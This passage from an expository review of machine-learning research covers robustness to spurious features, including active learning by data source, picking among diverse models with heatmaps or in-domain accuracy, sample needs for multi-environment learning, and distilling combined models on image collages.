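In active learning, a program picks the pictures that people should label, usually those about which a single model is most uncertain. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails when the training data contain a spurious feature. A model that has learned to rely on the background can be confidently wrong about a bird on a pavement, so the program doesn't ask for the label that would expose the mistake.

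Suppose the background model gives "bird" a probability of 0.02 for this picture, while the outline model gives it 0.98. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, ranges from 0 to 0.69 for two classes. It is only 0.10 for each model, but their predictions differ by 0.96. A program that selects pictures on which the models disagree would choose this one.

Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues train only one classifier, so they use the source of each picture, such as the camera or the country. Their program averages the model's uncertainty over all the unlabelled pictures from each source and requests labels from the sources with the highest averages. Sampling equally from every source would waste labels, because two countries such as Portugal and Spain may have similar birds in similar places. Averaging also evens out errors in the uncertainty estimates for individual pictures.

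They report better worst-group accuracy than standard active learning. Like DivDis, the method can only select from pictures already collected, so neither would help if every bird in the unlabelled pictures were in front of the sky.

### Choosing by looking at what the models use

People can use heatmaps to choose a model without any labels from the new conditions. Lee and colleagues point out that the heatmaps for a single training picture show which DivDis head uses the digit and which uses the vehicle, so anyone who knows that the task is about vehicles can pick the right head. In 2021, Teney and colleagues suggested using maps of the input gradients in the same way. Lee and colleagues add that a program could compare the heatmaps with the outlines or boxes people have drawn around objects in datasets such as ImageNet.

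Choosing a model by its heatmaps works best when the features are in different places. A heatmap can't show whether a model recognises a traffic sign by its colour or its shape, because both cover the same pixels. The person choosing must also know which feature is the right one. For tumour images that vary between hospitals, even a pathologist may not know which visual property a model should ignore. Users who edit a prototype network make the same kind of judgement about one prototype at a time.

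### Whether in-domain accuracy can guide the choice

The simplest rule would be to pick the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. On the collages, this would always select a model that relies on the digit, which is the kind standard training finds anyway.

Published work disagrees on how well the rule works in general. In 2022, Teney and colleagues argued that in-domain accuracy can't be relied on without further assumptions. They criticised two papers for suggesting otherwise, including one by Miller and colleagues (2021) whose title includes the words "strong correlation between out-of-distribution and in-distribution generalization". On Camelyon17, Teney and colleagues found no correlation between in-domain accuracy and accuracy at either the validation or the test hospital. They accept that the rule may work as a heuristic because of some structure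 in real data. Teney, Oh and Abbasnejad then used the gradient penalty in a paper whose title states a stronger result, *ID and OOD performance are sometimes inversely correlated on real-world datasets* (2022).

All three patterns are possible, depending on how the models in a set differ. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of the training pictures and is random in the new conditions:

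| Model | In-domain accuracy (%) | Accuracy with random backgrounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outline, partly trained | 80 | 80 |
| Outline, fully trained | 90 | 90 |
| Background | 95 | 50 |

If a set contains only the two outline models, the one with higher in-domain accuracy is also more accurate in the new conditions, but if it contains the fully trained outline model and the background model, the one with higher in-domain accuracy is less accurate there. Ordinary sets of networks may vary mostly in how well they have learned similar features, which would make in-domain accuracy and accuracy in new conditions positively correlated. Training with a diversity penalty makes models vary in which features they use, so in-domain accuracy may become a worse guide for choosing among them, even though these are the sets where a guide is needed.

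In-domain accuracy can still help in choosing the strength of a penalty. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on Waterbirds with many combinations of weights for its two extra terms. Settings that gave high in-domain accuracy also tended to give high average and worst-group accuracy in the new conditions, and CelebA showed a similar trend. This is probably because badly chosen weights damage all the heads at once, which lowers accuracy on in-domain images too. In-domain accuracy doesn't show which head to pick after training, however.

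### Data from several conditions

Labelled data collected under several conditions, or environments, can also identify the right feature, because a spurious feature's relation to the label may change between environments while a stable feature's relation stays the same. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how much data and computing this takes. Zhou and colleagues don't train sets of diverse models, but their results apply to anyone who hopes to use the data to choose a model.

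They measure how different the environments are with a number $\gamma$, which is based on how much the average value of a spurious feature shifts between environments when the stable features are held fixed. If two photo collections both have sky behind 90% of the birds, comparing them says nothing about whether sky is spurious, however many pictures they contain. For a simplified model with linear relations and normally distributed data, Zhou and colleagues prove that recovering the stable features becomes possible at a sample size per environment proportional to

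$$\frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $k$ the number of stable ones and $E$ the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each one, while doubling $\gamma$ cuts it to a quarter. The formula assumes that the environments shift every spurious direction, since a large shift in one direction says nothing about the others.

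In their artificial data with 20 features, a method identified 20% of the stable features when $\gamma$ was 0.1 and 100% when it was 0.6. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 raised the share identified from 70% to 100%. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of standard training was 68% with what they call "low diversity" and 84% with "high diversity". That comparison is less clear because they produced high diversity by removing the bias the environments shared. This made the background less predictive overall, so the task became easier as well as more varied.

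They also prove that, if a certain problem of finding a few relevant inputs among many is as hard as they assume, there are datasets in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm would. On artificial data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search. The proof covers only worst cases and depends on an unproven assumption, so it doesn't show that the stable feature is this hard to find in photographs. But when a training method fails to find the stable feature, the data may still have been sufficient to identify it.

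### Building one model from several

If a useful feature is divided among several models, choosing only one of them discards the parts of the feature that the others use. Teney and colleagues therefore use the masks from fine-tuning to combine models. They take the two models with the highest accuracy on out-of-distribution validation data and train a new model from scratch, without penalties, on the pixels assigned to either of them. They repeat this with further pairs as long as accuracy improves, usually two or three times. They call this distillation, a word that more often means training one network to copy another's outputs. Here the new model learns from the original labels, and the old models only determine which pixels it is trained on.

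If one model uses the bird's beak, another its wing and a third the sky, the average of their predictions still depends partly on the sky. By contrast, a model distilled from the first two is trained on images that contain both the beak and the wing, with random values in place of the sky. It can also learn from combinations of beak and wing that neither original model could use.

On the collages, distillation worked best with a large set of 24 models, probably because a larger set divides each tile among more models. After three rounds of combining, the best models reached 92.3% on the house numbers, 80.8% on the clothes and 68.5% on the vehicles. The average over the four test sets was 85.4%, compared with 84.8% after masked fine-tuning and 85.5% for networks trained on data from each test condition. Most of the recovery therefore came from fine-tuning, and a single round of combining lowered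 the average slightly, to 84.4%.

The gains on Camelyon17 were also small. Across the ten pretrained networks, fine-tuning and distillation together added 0.8 points to the accuracy of the best classifier on average. They did not lower it for any network, and the largest gain was 2.9 points.

The 85.4% is an average over different combined models, each built for one tile. No single model could reach it. The tiles in the test collages can show their two classes in 16 equally likely combinations, and the test sets differ only in which tile determines the label. Whatever a classifier answers for a collage, the answer is right in as many of the four test sets as there are tiles that agree with it. The best strategy is to go with the majority of the tiles. All four tiles agree in 2 of the combinations, three agree in 8, and the tiles are evenly split in 6, so the highest possible average is

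$$\frac{2\times4+8\times3+6\times2}{16\times4}=68.75\%$$

A perfect digit classifier already averages 62.5%. This explains why Teney and colleagues found that averaging the models' predictions "completely failed" on the collages. Distillation can do better on a given test set only because we already know from the validation data which tile matters there.
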